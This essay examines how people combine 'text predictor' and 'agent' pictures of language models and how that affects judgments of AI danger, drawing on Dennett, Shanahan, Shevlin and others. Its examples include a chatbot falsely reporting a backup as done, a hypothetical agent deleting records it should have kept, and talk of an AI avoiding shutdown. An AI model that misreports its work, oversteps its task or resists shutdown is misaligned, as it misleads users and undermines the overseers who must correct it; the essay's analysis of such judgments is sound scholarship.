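# Contradictory beliefs about language models and their effect on judgments of AI danger

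## Two common pictures of a language model

A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text. They usually train it further and then build it into a product, such as a chatbot that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. People commonly explain how these products behave in two ways. In the statistics picture, a language model is only a text predictor or pattern matcher. In the agent picture, it has goals, intentions or a will of its own. Many people, including experts, use both pictures, and it is an open question how well they can judge dangerous AI behaviour while doing so.

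Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot to back up a shared folder. The chatbot replies that the backup is complete, but the next morning no backup exists. When a colleague finds this worrying, the manager shrugs and says the chatbot is "just autocomplete", which is a reason to relax. A minute later she remembers that it gave the same false answer when she asked again, and she says it lied to protect itself, which is a reason to take it off the office network. She has a mixed theory, meaning that she uses both pictures, at once or by turns. Each remark is partly right, and the way developers build a chatbot explains why.

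### From predicting text to taking actions

Training starts with a very large body of text, which software splits into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the average penalty falls. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, which is very different from a table of stored replies. After training, the weights stay fixed while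 people use the model.

A model at this stage only continues text. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the example of a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets "Neil Armstrong". In his view, the user has really asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence in publicly available written English. Developers can make such a model converse by placing a hidden script, in which a human talks to a clever and knowledgeable AI agent, before the user's words. The model continues the script, so the "I" in a chatbot's replies starts out as a character in a dialogue.

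For most products, developers train the model further. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's preferences among answers as a reward signal, which makes highly rewarded answers more probable. Lin stresses that both methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they don't simply add a removable filter to a neutral predictor. This later training also accounts for a growing share of what models can do, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment. It may also be relevant to the missing backup, because if the people rating answers liked confident reports of success and couldn't check them, training would make such reports more likely, whether or not they were true.

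When a user sends a message, the model produces probabilities for possible next tokens, and a separate rule picks each token. The rule may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random from the most likely few. A setting called temperature controls how often the random draws pick less likely tokens. Because of these draws, the same question can get different answers, and a startling reply may be only one of many possible ones. Finding out whether a model tends to give that reply requires asking the question many times.

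In the last step, software around the model turns text into action by treating certain outputs as commands to search the web, run a program or change a file. It carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Lin points out that this loop can work as a decision-making controller even though every pass through the model is still next-token prediction. Adding tools can greatly improve performance. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

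So the manager's chatbot may have run a backup command that failed, or it may have run no command and only written the sentence that usually ends such an exchange. The record of commands would show which, but she wouldn't think to check it if she had settled on "just autocomplete" or "it lied" as the explanation.

### Folk theories, and a lesson from thermostats

Hardly anyone keeps all of this in mind while using a chatbot. People rely instead on a folk theory, which is an informal and often partial explanation of how something works. They use it to predict what the thing will do and to decide how to act. Calling a theory "folk" implies nothing about the education of the person who holds it. Lin notes that the same researcher can hold both informal and technical accounts.

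A mental model is the inner representation a person uses to predict a particular system. In research on computer use, the term overlaps with "folk theory". Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, distinguish the two roughly as follows. A mental model must let a person predict what would happen if they acted differently, but it need not match how the system works; people operate refrigerators without knowing any thermodynamics. Folk theories are broader and can include beliefs about the goals of the company behind a product. The paper also cites earlier research in which users held several conflicting theories of one system.

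*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) is the classic study of how much harm a wrong theory does. Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats and found two theories. Under the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. Heating engineers regard this as simplified but essentially correct. Under the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a gas pedal controls an engine, so a higher setting warms the house faster. This is wrong for an ordinary furnace, which runs at a constant rate.

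Yet the valve theory worked well for the people who held it. It implies that people should turn the dial up in cold weather, which is often right because outlying rooms lose heat. It also implies that someone coming into a cold house should set the dial high for a while, which makes sense because cold walls and clothes keep people feeling chilly after the air has reached the right temperature. Most importantly, it implies that lower settings burn less fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who held the feedback theory, thought turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to work so hard in the morning. His theory of the thermostat was better, but he drew a worse conclusion from it because he had no theory of how houses lose heat. The valve theory also had drawbacks, mainly needless fiddling with the dial and fuel wasted when someone forgot to turn it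 back down.

The evidence for this is limited. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, based on his focused interviews with 12 people and two small studies by others. He had two years of thermostat records from 26 New Jersey houses but no interviews with the people who lived in them, so the link between theory and recorded behaviour is a guess. He also suspected, without formal data, that most people combined both theories. One informant, Bill, held the valve theory in detail but briefly adopted a feedback explanation to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Months later, he said he had forgotten the feedback explanation and had probably gone back to his old habits.

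People described the more accurate theory of thermostats in human terms. From remarks about the thermostat "feeling it is too cold", Kempton inferred that they pictured a little person with a hand on the switch. So describing a language model in human terms doesn't prove that someone has a bad theory of it. But there is less reason to expect a wrong theory about an AI agent to do little harm. A thermostat has one dial, and its owner finds out within the hour whether the room is warm. An AI agent can do many things, and a person who wrongly decides that its behaviour was harmless may not find out for a long time.

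### The statistics picture

The best-known slogan for this picture comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. They argue that people use words to convey something to a listener whose state of mind they try to take into account, but training data contains only the words. A model trained on it learns which forms go together without access to what anyone meant by them. When its output seems coherent, they argue, that is because human readers cannot help looking for a meaning and an intention behind fluent language. The model, they wrote, works "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

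That passage was part of a broad warning about the scale of language models. Bender and colleagues also objected to the energy and money that large models consume, to training collections too big to document, to the prejudices in internet text, and to the research effort devoted to beating language tests. The paper became famous because of a dispute at Google. In December 2020 Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, tweeted that it had fired her after a dispute over the paper, and Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021) reports that searches for "large language models" jumped the following week. People then repeated the passage's phrase without the rest of the argument. Lin groups it with "glorified autocomplete" and "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" as descriptions that became folk theories once people used them as complete accounts of these systems.

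Shanahan offers a more careful version, which separates the bare model from the system around it. He argues that the bare model cannot check a sentence against anything outside its text, so saying it has beliefs is like saying an encyclopedia believes its entries. He thinks the idea of belief at least makes sense for the whole system, although the simple question-answering systems he discusses do not qualify. He expressly declines to argue that no system built on a language model ever could.

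In this form, the statistics picture is hard to fault as an account of what a single pass through the model computes. But "nothing more" is unjustified, because knowing that a system predicts tokens isn't enough to work out what it can cause once software executes its output. Bender and colleagues never treated the lack of intention as reassuring. One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

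### The agent picture

The strongest case for the agent picture does not assume that the model has a soul or feelings. If a system receives a task, issues commands, reads the results and tries another route when one fails, the easiest way to predict its behavior is to ask what it is trying to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. Training provides a second argument. It rewards good predictions but doesn't specify how the model must make them, so if something like planning improves predictions, training may produce it. Shanahan takes this argument seriously and answers that no mechanism inside the bare model could be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. That is a good answer about belief but a weaker one about goals, since a device such as a thermostat can steer towards a result with no notion of truth.

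Lin objects that people see competence and assume agency. Chatbots speak in the first person and sound socially at ease partly because developers trained and packaged them that way, and he holds that current systems lack unified beliefs and intentions. On this view, "proto-agent" and "parrot" are equally inflated slogans.

The agent picture became notorious through Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job was to check the company's chatbot LaMDA for prejudice. He asked it about religion, and he recalled in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) that "one day it told me it had a soul". Other replies mentioned loneliness and a fear of being turned off. In June 2022 he said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. Google had already put him on leave for breaking confidentiality. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* mentions that he had hired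 a lawyer to defend the chatbot's right to exist. Google dismissed him in July, and Reuters' *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022) quotes the company calling his claims "wholly unfounded". Almost all other researchers agreed with Google. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared LaMDA to a phone that suggests "restaurant" after "I want to go to the", and compared its apparent mind to the face people see in the moon.

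Lemoine's main evidence was that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" over six months about what it wanted, as he put it in *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* (Cabral, 2022). An agent with wants would be consistent, but so would a model without wants if its weights were fixed and it kept getting similar questions. Readers can't tell from the transcript he published which of these LaMDA was. Lemoine says in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022) that he and a colleague combined several sessions to make the transcript and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies.

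The case also shows that both pictures can appear in a single remark. The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* repeats Lemoine's comment that if he had not known LaMDA was a recently built computer program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. The case also shows how readily people merge the question of whether a system has feelings with the question of whether it has goals. Lemoine's critics had good grounds to deny that LaMDA had feelings, but a system could pursue a goal without feeling anything, so those grounds do not settle whether some other system has goals.

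### Oversight judgments and the errors in them

An oversight judgment is a decision about whether AI behaviour is dangerous, who is responsible for it, and whether to trust, check, restrict or stop the system. The office manager makes one when she decides whether to give the chatbot access to the shared folder again. Developers make them before releasing a model, as do the evaluators who test models for dangerous behaviour. Journalists make them when they choose how to report an incident, and voters and regulators make them about whole classes of products. Courts also make them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

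A judgment of danger can be wrong by treating dangerous behaviour as harmless (a miss) or harmless behaviour as dangerous (a false alarm). The obvious hypothesis is that the statistics picture causes misses, because a mere text predictor seems to lack anything that could make it dangerous, and that the agent picture causes false alarms, because an odd sentence looks like evidence of a motive. Lin makes a related claim, which he argues for but does not test, that the parrot view understates risks while the view of models as near-persons diverts debate towards AI rights.

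A test would have to count both misses and false alarms. Two readers might review the same twenty incident reports, ten of which describe dangerous behaviour. The first flags five of the dangerous cases and one harmless case, which makes five misses and one false alarm. The second flags nine dangerous cases and six harmless ones, which makes one miss and six false alarms. The second reader is more suspicious, but she makes seven errors to the first reader's six, so she is no better at telling the cases apart. A study that recorded only how worried people were would show the difference in suspicion but would not measure accuracy.

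There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Bender and colleagues held the statistics picture and still raised an alarm. Lemoine held the agent picture, which led him to protect LaMDA rather than restrict it. Someone who sees a friendly agent may trust it too much and miss a danger that a more detached observer would notice. The prediction is even less clear for people with a mixed theory. The manager might miss a real danger one day and raise a false alarm the next, depending on which picture came to mind, or holding both beliefs might keep her from making either mistake. To find out, researchers would need to measure both beliefs in the same person and then test that person's judgment on cases where the danger is already known.

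## Deciding whether two beliefs about a model contradict each other

The office manager's two remarks sound contradictory, because a chatbot that is just autocomplete could hardly have lied to protect itself. But people often say things about computers that sound contradictory and aren't, so a researcher who counted every such pair as a contradiction would overestimate how confused people are.

Two beliefs contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same thing, in the same sense, at the same time. Checking this for a language model requires knowing what each belief is about, since "it" may refer to the trained model, the product around it or some future AI. It also requires knowing what the person means by their words, since "it wants" may describe how a system behaves or what it feels. Once this is clear, the beliefs are contradictory if no possible system would make both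 true. They are in tension if some system would, but learning that one is true should lower a person's confidence in the other. Otherwise they are compatible.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains the intentional stance with the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would start with the state of the hardware and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of her own move through the circuits to the computer's reply. This would work in principle but take absurdly long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, she would ignore the physics and predict the move from the program, assuming that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, she would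 assume that the computer has the goal of winning and information about the position, and then work out the best move for a player with that goal and information.

Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had to use the intentional stance and assume the program would find the best move. Predictions made this way fail when the program plays badly.

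His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer predicts its moves, not that the computer really has them. Someone who prefers to speak of stored information and goal settings will make the same predictions. A person can also change stance without being inconsistent, treating the computer as a rational opponent during a game, as a program while redesigning it and as a physical object while repairing it.

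The missing backup can be described in the same three ways, and all three descriptions could be right. A technician might find that a server had lost power. A programmer might find that the software never recognised the model's output as a command. The manager, who only wants to know what the chatbot will say next, may do best to assume that it is trying to satisfy her.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) applies a related scheme, from the cognitive scientist David Marr, to language models. Marr's computational level describes what a system does and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical machinery. Shevlin's example is how people sense temperature. The purpose is to tell whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The procedure compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors.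 The machinery is nerve cells in the skin and a pathway through the spinal cord to the brain. A description of the nerve cells doesn't contradict a description of their purpose.

Shevlin puts a language model's next-token prediction at the computational level and matrix multiplication, the arithmetic inside the model, at the algorithmic level. Neither description rules out a psychological one. Scientists hope to describe human beings at all three levels, and few expect to stop saying that people want things once they succeed. So "it has no goal" doesn't follow from "it predicts tokens". This doesn't establish that a model has a goal, because a pocket calculator can also be described at each level, and adding that it wants the right answer doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

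The word "goal" is easy to misread here. In Marr's scheme, it means what a system is for, so a temperature sensor has a goal even though it doesn't want anything. Accurate prediction is the goal of a language model's initial training in the same sense, which leaves open what the finished model pursues, if anything.

### The training objective and the deployed system

Lin traces six common misconceptions to confusions of this sort. Four are single claims: that language models are just autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, that they merely memorise their training data, and that later training adds only a removable filter. The other two are pairs of opposite errors: that a model remembers everything about its users or nothing, and that it thinks like a human or understands nothing. Lin finds some truth in each and looks for the distinction it blurs.

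Two beliefs about a chatbot's memory can seem to contradict each other when they are about different parts of the product. A model's weights stay fixed during use, so they retain nothing from a conversation. But the product may store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. If someone says that the chatbot never learns from her chats and also that it remembered her daughter's name, both beliefs may be true, the first about the weights and the second about the notes.

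For beliefs about goals, the distinction between the training objective and the deployed system matters more. The objective is the score that training improves, and it helps explain how the weights got their values. The deployed system contains those weights along with hidden instructions, a rule for picking tokens, tools, any stored memory and a way of working with people. Results can change a great deal while the model stays the same. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial using the same cases, doctor and model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis. The doctors' accuracy rose to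 between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

Two claims about a model's behaviour can seem contradictory and both be true if they describe different deployments. Lin gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and training has also built a tendency to refuse into the weights. Because DeepSeek published the weights, outside groups were able to alter them and produce versions that answer. So "it refuses to discuss Tiananmen" and "it discusses Tiananmen freely" can both be true of DeepSeek-R1, depending on which deployment the speaker means. Similarly, "it can't do anything, it only writes" is true of a bare model but false of an agent with access to a company's files.

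### Competence and agency

Lin also distinguishes task competence from agency. Competence is the ability to do a task reliably, which testers can measure. Agency, as he uses the word, involves unified beliefs and intentions. He criticises people who see competence and assume agency, as well as those who take the absence of a humanlike mind as proof that the skill is fake. He wants both groups to ask which tasks the system can reliably perform and what agency they are attributing to it without saying so.

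This advice works well for diagnosis, since a system can name the right disease without wanting the patient to recover. It works less well for an agent that works on a task for hours and looks for another method whenever one fails. Testers can measure this persistence as a competence, but it is also much of what some philosophers mean by having a goal. So Lin's view that current systems lack unified intentions is still disputed, and a person who disagrees with it isn't necessarily confused.

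### When mental words mislead

How seriously a speaker means "the chatbot thinks the backup exists" also affects whether it conflicts with "chatbots don't think". Shanahan observes that people happily say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. This is harmless because nobody takes the remark seriously enough to ask the watch to get the time right next year. People can more easily take such talk seriously when it is about a language model, because telling one to "think step by step" can improve its answers.

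In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks a simple system built on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice asked because she wants to know, and he could look at a map or argue the point if she doubted him. The system has only continued a text, and although it is natural to say that it knew the answer too, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan compares it to knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", which is not knowledge of any fact about twinkling. He therefore warns researchers against using "believes" and "thinks" carelessly in scientific papers or when speaking to policymakers or the press.

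Some readers took this as an argument that systems built on language models cannot have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. His claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks the answer varies with the system. The word fits best when someone checks whether a pot is full of water and then speaks and acts differently because of what she found. A plain chatbot can't do that. Applying the word requires less caution as developers add vision, web access, the ability to run programs and eventually a robot body. An agent that lists the contents of a backup folder, finds it empty and runs the backup again is doing a simple version of what the person checking the pot does. Someone who denied beliefs to the chatbots of 2022 and ascribes them to the agents of 2026 may be consistent, because she is talking about different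 systems.

Shevlin distinguishes between ironic and unironic attributions of mental states. An attribution is ironic if the speaker doesn't intend it literally, as when a reader says what a character in a novel wants. It is unironic if the speaker would stand by it on reflection, as when someone says that the dog is anxious because of the thunder. Lemoine's attributions to LaMDA were fairly clearly unironic, since he took risks that would make little sense if he hadn't meant them. Many users are harder to classify, and some may not know how seriously they mean what they say. The distinction matters for the test because "chatbots want nothing" contradicts "it wants to please me" only if the second remark is unironic.

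### Three views of machine minds

Shevlin sorts opinion into three frameworks by asking whether language models have any mental states and whether it is appropriate for users to attribute such states to them. He sets consciousness aside and considers the states people use in everyday explanations, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.

People who hold the "mindless machines" view answer no to both questions. *AI and World Models* (2026) states the view bluntly, denying that a language model contains any beliefs, feelings or intelligence and holding that the instinct to assume otherwise has created a major problem in the use of AI. A common argument for the view is that prediction and arithmetic already explain everything a model does, so mental states have nothing left to explain. Marr's levels show why this argument is weak, since the same reasoning would imply that humans have no mental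 states once neuroscience was complete. *AI and World Models* also uses "intentional stance" to mean an instinct to infer minds, whereas Dennett meant a method of prediction that people can use without deciding whether a mind is there.

Shevlin thinks the view is stronger for some mental states than for others. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they do well at tasks such as rotating an object in the mind. The usual conclusion is that they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery. So the concept of imagery is partly about how a mind does something. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and counts pain and nausea among them. Belief and desire are comparatively "shallow", because people ascribe them from behaviour and care less about what produces it. Facts about how a language model works are therefore strong evidence against its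 feeling nausea but only weak evidence against its having a goal.

On the "mere roleplay" view, models have no mental states, but people can still talk as if they did, as they do about fictional characters. Shevlin adapted the view from a proposal by Shanahan and two colleagues, who recommended comparing models to characters but did not deny that models have mental states. The view accounts well for what chatbots say about themselves. A model trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, because people constantly write about theirs. Some of what models say about themselves is plainly false. When Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's offices, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

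Shevlin's practical objection is that readers easily remember that a character is fictional, but developers often design companion chatbots to weaken that detachment. His more fundamental objection is that if a chatbot merely plays a part, something must explain why the part is consistent. An actor who plays an angry man need not be angry, but he does intend to seem angry, and that intention explains his performance. Perhaps a chatbot needs nothing like a performer. In the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result is a picture that nobody planned. Shevlin finds this comparison apt for models straight out of initial training, which drift between voices, but less apt for products that keep a steady character while they search the web, take in new information and cooperate with other systems. This is an argument from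 the best available explanation, so it would weaken if researchers could show how training produces a steady character without anything that deserves to be called an intention.

On the third view, language models are "minimal cognitive agents", with something like beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Shevlin is sympathetic to this view. He points out that people often ascribe these states because of a steady pattern of behaviour. A colleague who routinely buys lottery tickets presumably wants to win, whatever she is thinking at the moment. This standard risks including too many systems, since a chess computer also behaves as if it wants to win. Shevlin replies that the computer's "beliefs" concern one game, while a language model's cover almost everything people can put into words and can combine to guide action. He also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along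 several dimensions, such as responsiveness to evidence and emotional weight. Language models would differ from people on some of these, partly because they lose much of what they pick up in a conversation when it ends. On this approach, the question of whether a model believes something may no longer have a yes-or-no answer.

### The case for beliefs and desires

The strength of the case for the third view depends on what beliefs and desires are. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Dennett, a system has them if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, require the explanation to be fairly simple and to predict what would happen in many other circumstances. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is simple, but it predicts less accurately than an explanation based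 on gravity. Explaining a customer's purchase of coffee from the biology of her cells would be enormously complicated and gain too little accuracy to be worth it. On this account, then, the customer has desires and the apple doesn't. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a similar restriction, meant to exclude thermometers, which requires mental explanations to work better than explanations that treat the thing as a physical object or an artefact.

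Lederman and Mahowald use this standard to argue against the view that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, only passes on meanings that people put into its data. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the committee that oversaw the Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have copied the connection. If the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, that would explain its answer and also predict its replies to further questions about Starlight.

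The example is suggestive, but Lederman and Mahowald say that establishing how reliably models do this would take much more work. They also conclude that the example should raise a person's confidence that models have intentions only if she gives interpretationism, or a theory like it, some chance of being true.

Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour, so well-explained behaviour is not enough. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models at least have inner states that represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a separate program to read the model's internal activity and guess whether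 each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the internal activity that stood for a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. A system that only predicts the next item in a sequence can evidently do so by keeping track of what the sequence is about.

A model can keep track of a game board without wanting to win. A desire requires a stable tendency to act, and a small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently. In the 2024 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write poetry. Or the model may have a single goal behind all its varied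 behavior, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes.

Both replies have problems. An agent that lasts for one conversation is unlikely to have long-term ambitions. And if inconsistent answers count as signs of lying, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that a model has no beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a related problem: models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This complicates any claim that a model in a safety experiment believed or intended something.

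Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of desires open, although in their 2026 version they count agents that carry out long tasks with code editors and web browsers as striking new evidence. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that agents built on language models have beliefs and desires under all viable interpretationist theories, and under a family of theories that identify beliefs with tendencies to behave in certain ways. Since philosophers haven't settled which theory is right, a person can reasonably say either that today's agents have goals or that they have none, but not both about the same agent in the same sense.

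### Six pairs of beliefs

The table shows the results of the test for six pairs. Each statement is meant literally, and "it" refers to the same AI agent throughout a row.

| One belief | Another belief | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only predicts text. | It acts as if it has a goal. | Compatible | Prediction describes each pass through the model; the goal describes what the whole system does. |
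| It feels nothing. | It may work to prevent its own shutdown. | Compatible | A system can steer towards a result without feeling anything. |
| Small changes in wording change what it does. | It has a lasting goal of its own. | In tension | A lasting goal should show itself under many wordings, though a system could hide one. |
| It says it fears shutdown because people write such things. | It wants to avoid shutdown. | In tension | The explanation from training removes most of the support that the statement gave. |
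| No AI can ever have goals. | A sufficiently advanced AI will want to survive. | Contradictory | Wanting to survive is having a goal. |
| It has no beliefs or intentions. | It lied to me on purpose. | Contradictory | Lying on purpose requires an intention. |

The first pair of beliefs is compatible if "only" means that each pass does nothing except predict the next token, but contradictory if it means that no other description of the agent could be true.

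Invented numbers can illustrate the tension between the two beliefs about fear of shutdown. Suppose a user starts with a 10% probability that a chatbot wants to avoid shutdown. She assumes that a chatbot that wants this would say so 90% of the time, and that one that doesn't would say so 10% of the time. When the chatbot says it, her probability should rise to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. Then she learns that models trained on human writing say such things 80% of the time even when they don't want to avoid shutdown. Her probability should now be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. She can still believe that the chatbot wants to avoid shutdown, but she needs other evidence, such as what it does when it could prevent a shutdown.

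The beliefs about goals and survival cannot both be true, but they could both be false, because an AI might be able to have goals without caring about survival. A person who holds both might explain that by "no AI" she meant no present system, or that "want" was a figure of speech. Either explanation would remove the contradiction, so an interviewer should ask what she meant before recording a contradiction.

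The same questions apply to the office manager's remarks. If "just autocomplete" describes how the chatbot produces sentences, and "it lied to protect itself" is a figure of speech for the fact that it repeats false reports, her remarks are compatible. If she means that it has no aims and also that it literally set out to save itself, they contradict each other. Taking it off the office network wouldn't show which she meant, because a tool that reports backups it never made should be taken off whether or not it has motives.

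### Switching between defensible beliefs

A person can also hold two compatible beliefs and reason badly with them. Suppose a salesman demonstrates an agent that sorts invoices and tells the customer that it understands her business and plans its work. A month later, the agent deletes records it should have kept. Now he says that it only predicts text, so nobody should infer that it planned the deletion. Both descriptions are defensible, since treating the agent as a planner predicts much of its behaviour, and each pass through its model produces a prediction. But if the agent planned the sorting, it might also have planned the deletion, and the fact that it predicts text can't rule that out without also ruling out a plan in the demonstration.

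People alarmed by AI can make the same mistake. A critic might treat one threatening reply as evidence of what a model really wants and a hundred polite replies as a product of training, even though the same training shaped all of them.

Dennett's reason for allowing a change of stance doesn't apply to either case. His chess player changes stance because her task has changed from playing against the computer to repairing it. The salesman's task both times is to explain what the agent did, and only the conclusion he wants has changed. One test is to imagine the same behaviour with the opposite outcome. If the deleted records had turned out to be fraudulent duplicates, would he have called the deletion text prediction or good judgement? Asking him in a questionnaire whether the agent plans and, separately, whether it predicts text wouldn't reveal the problem, because both answers would be reasonable.

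## Why one person can hold both pictures

The salesman changed his description of the agent to suit himself, but many people use both pictures when they have nothing to gain from it. Psychologists have proposed several causes, most of them before language models existed, and more than one may be at work in the same person. The causes matter for oversight because they may affect whether someone who becomes an expert in how models work loses the agent picture or still falls back on it when she is busy or surprised.

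### Social habits

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass of Stanford University and his colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers. In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if they wanted to spare its feelings. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) note that people can be polite to a computer without being aware of it. The computer does not need a face or a voice to prompt a social response. In another experiment, which used only on-screen text, people with dominant personalities disliked a computer that used passive wording.

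Nass and Moon describe politeness towards computers as overlearned, meaning that people have practised it on each other so often that they do it automatically. They argue that anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to something that isn't human, cannot explain their results, because users know that a computer doesn't warrant human treatment and are polite to it anyway. So a person can sincerely hold the statistics picture and still behave as if a chatbot had feelings.

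Politeness is weak evidence that someone holds the agent picture, because people can thank a chatbot without believing that it wants thanks. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) separates habits like adding "please" to a request from responses that seem to involve more, such as feeling chastened when a chatbot disagrees. She explains the second kind in evolutionary terms. Until recently, only living bodies could keep up a fluent conversation that responded to the listener, so human brains came to treat such conversation as a sign of an agent, and knowing that the speaker is a machine doesn't cancel the response. Macrine offers no new experiment to support this hypothesis, but it can be tested. If it is right, the strength of the response should depend on how closely a system's behaviour resembles a living partner's, whatever the user believes about the system.

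Social responses to machines may also fade. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, concludes that the theory behind Nass's experiments, "Computers Are Social Actors", no longer holds for the machines that inspired it. If familiarity wore the response away, the same could happen with chatbots. But desktop computers may give too few social signals to impress people who now have machines that talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar argument from some philosophers, who hold that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but survives long exchanges with a language model.

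### The need to predict and the wish for company

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of when people humanise things. People do this more when knowledge about human beings comes to mind easily and seems to fit, when they need to understand and predict the thing, and when they want company. Conversation with a chatbot constantly brings knowledge about people to mind, but the other two factors vary from hour to hour. Without learning anything new about a chatbot, an office worker might think of it as software while it formats her spreadsheets, as a schemer when it does something she can't explain, and as a friend when she is alone in the evening.

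If people picture a system as an agent because they need to predict it, experience should weaken that picture, because experienced users have other ways to anticipate what the system will do. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a test of this idea with 122 American students. They read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital. In one version, the chatbot tried to give accurate advice and made an error. In the other, a company had designed the chatbot to give accurate advice, and it generated a dangerous recommendation. The students rated the AI's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100.

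The quarter of the students with the least experience of AI gave the chatbot an average responsibility rating of 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. The wording that presented the chatbot as an agent raised the ratings only among less experienced students. Both results fit the three-factor theory. However, students' general tendency to humanise animals, nature and devices, measured by a questionnaire, did not predict their ratings, which counts against the theory. "More experienced" can also still mean little experience, since half the students rated their own experience at 10 or less on a scale from 1 to 100. A student may also call a chatbot responsible in the way that faulty brakes are responsible for a crash, without thinking that it has intentions.

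Even if the theory is right about when people adopt the agent picture, it doesn't explain what happens to the statistics picture. Research on how people learn science suggests that people can use one picture without losing the other.

### New explanations on top of old ones

Children tend to start school believing that air is empty space, that the sun travels around the Earth, and that things are alive if they move by themselves. Judging by exam results, teachers seem to replace these theories with better ones. In 2012, the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel published a study that looked for traces of the old theories by measuring how long students took to answer questions.

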